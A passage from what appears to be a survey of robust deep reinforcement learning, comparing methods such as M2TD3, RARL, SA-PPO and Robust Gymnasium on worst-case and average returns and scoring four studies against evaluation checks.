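| NR-MDP, an opponent that alters the actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than randomization but worse average performance, so the choice between them depends on which matters more. RARL did better than ordinary TD3 in the worst case but worse on average.

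M2TD3's worst-case lead is less certain than it appears from the table. If the printed spreads are standard deviations over the ten seeds, its lead over randomization exceeds two standard errors only in Ant. Randomization is slightly ahead in HalfCheetah. In HumanoidStandup, where a robot must get up from the floor, the spreads are three to four times the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. Randomization's lead on the average score is clear in three of the five tasks.

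The paper's text states that RARL had a better worst-case score than randomization in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. In its results table, however, randomization had the better score in those three environments, and RARL led only in Ant and HumanoidStandup.

Hopper's default torso mass is 3.53, but the listed test range runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so every torso tested is lighter than the default. A Hopper result from this grid therefore doesn't replace a separate measurement of the return under default physics.

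*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers far more kinds of perturbation. Its suite has over 60 tasks, including some with robot arms, humanoids and teams of agents. A tester can change the agent's observations, the rewards it receives, its actions or the environment, and choose whether the changes are random or adversarial and how often they occur.

Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC along with four robust methods, including ATLA, and several methods for safe or multi-agent learning. In HalfCheetah, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions. The standard algorithms' performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when they had trained without noise. The results are mostly presented as curves, so there are few exact numbers to compare.

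Another attack used a large language model, which received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state. This attack needs no gradient, so gradient masking can't stop it. On Ant, it reduced PPO's return more than random noise from the same range (0.2 to 0.8) did, and more frequent attacks did more damage.

Many of their experiments use the same kind of disturbance in training and testing. Those results measure how well a method performs under a kind of disturbance used in training, so they don't satisfy the fifth check.

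A standard test suite can't replace an attack designed for the defence being checked. RobustRLlib's five observation tests consist of three kinds of random noise and the MAD attack at two strengths, with no learned adversary. The MAD attack requires a policy without memory, but ATLA-SA-PPO's policy has memory, so it is unclear how strong an attack it faced when it achieved its winning score. According to Chen and colleagues, *RoAd-RL* (2026) specializes in observation attacks and test-time defences. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust Gymnasium as promising but young and not yet widely adopted.

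### The checks applied to four studies

Five of the checks distinguish between the main experiments of four studies discussed in earlier sections. "Not reported" means the study describes no such test. The 2017 study fails the first check because it claims robustness to changed physics but attacks observations, and it gives no budget for two of its four tasks. SA-PPO passes the fourth check because Zhang and colleagues built new attacks to test it.

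| Check | Observation attack, 2017 | ARPL | SA-PPO | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and budget stated | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Control trained with random perturbations | Not reported | Met | Not reported | Not reported |
| New attack on the finished policy | Not reported | Not reported | Met | Not reported |
| Kinds of perturbation not used in training | Met | Not reported | Not reported | Met |
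| Results not limited to the best run | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
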